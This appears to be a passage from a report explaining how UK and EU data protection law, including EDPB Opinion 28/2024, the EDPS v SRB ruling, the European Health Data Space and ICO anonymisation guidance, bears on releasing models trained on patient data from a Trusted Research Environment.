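A TRE also has to decide whether a model is personal data, because data protection law applies if it is. Kerasidou and colleagues called this debatable in 2023. They also found that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, had not explained which controls a TRE needs before release or who is responsible for them. Responsibility may become even less clear after release, as other people retrain the model and combine it with new data.

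In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or that queries could produce such data, even unintentionally. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get such data, and can take into account how well the model resists known attacks and how well the developer has documented this.

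The default forest would be hard to defend under that test. The results for the retrained forest would support a claim that it is anonymous, but a regulator could still ask about patients the significance test might miss.

The decision also depends on the recipient. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* that the same coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can identify the people concerned. On that reasoning, a partner hospital that treated some of the intensive-care patients might be able to identify people whom a distant university could not, and a public release has to be safe against both.

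Under the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, researchers will work on health data in secure environments and will be able to download only non-personal data. A model that counts as personal data will therefore have to stay in the secure environment, however useful it is. Most of the regulation's rules on research use are due to apply from March 2029.

In the UK, the ICO's March 2025 guidance on anonymisation uses a "motivated intruder" test. The intruder is competent and determined, and can search the internet and public records, but does not normally have specialist skills or equipment. A TRE that runs LiRA assumes a more capable attacker than this test normally requires. That is reasonable for a file the TRE cannot recall, since software for such attacks is free and future users of the model may be better at them than current users. The ICO began reviewing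 its guidance after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed parts of data protection law, so a TRE should check the current version.
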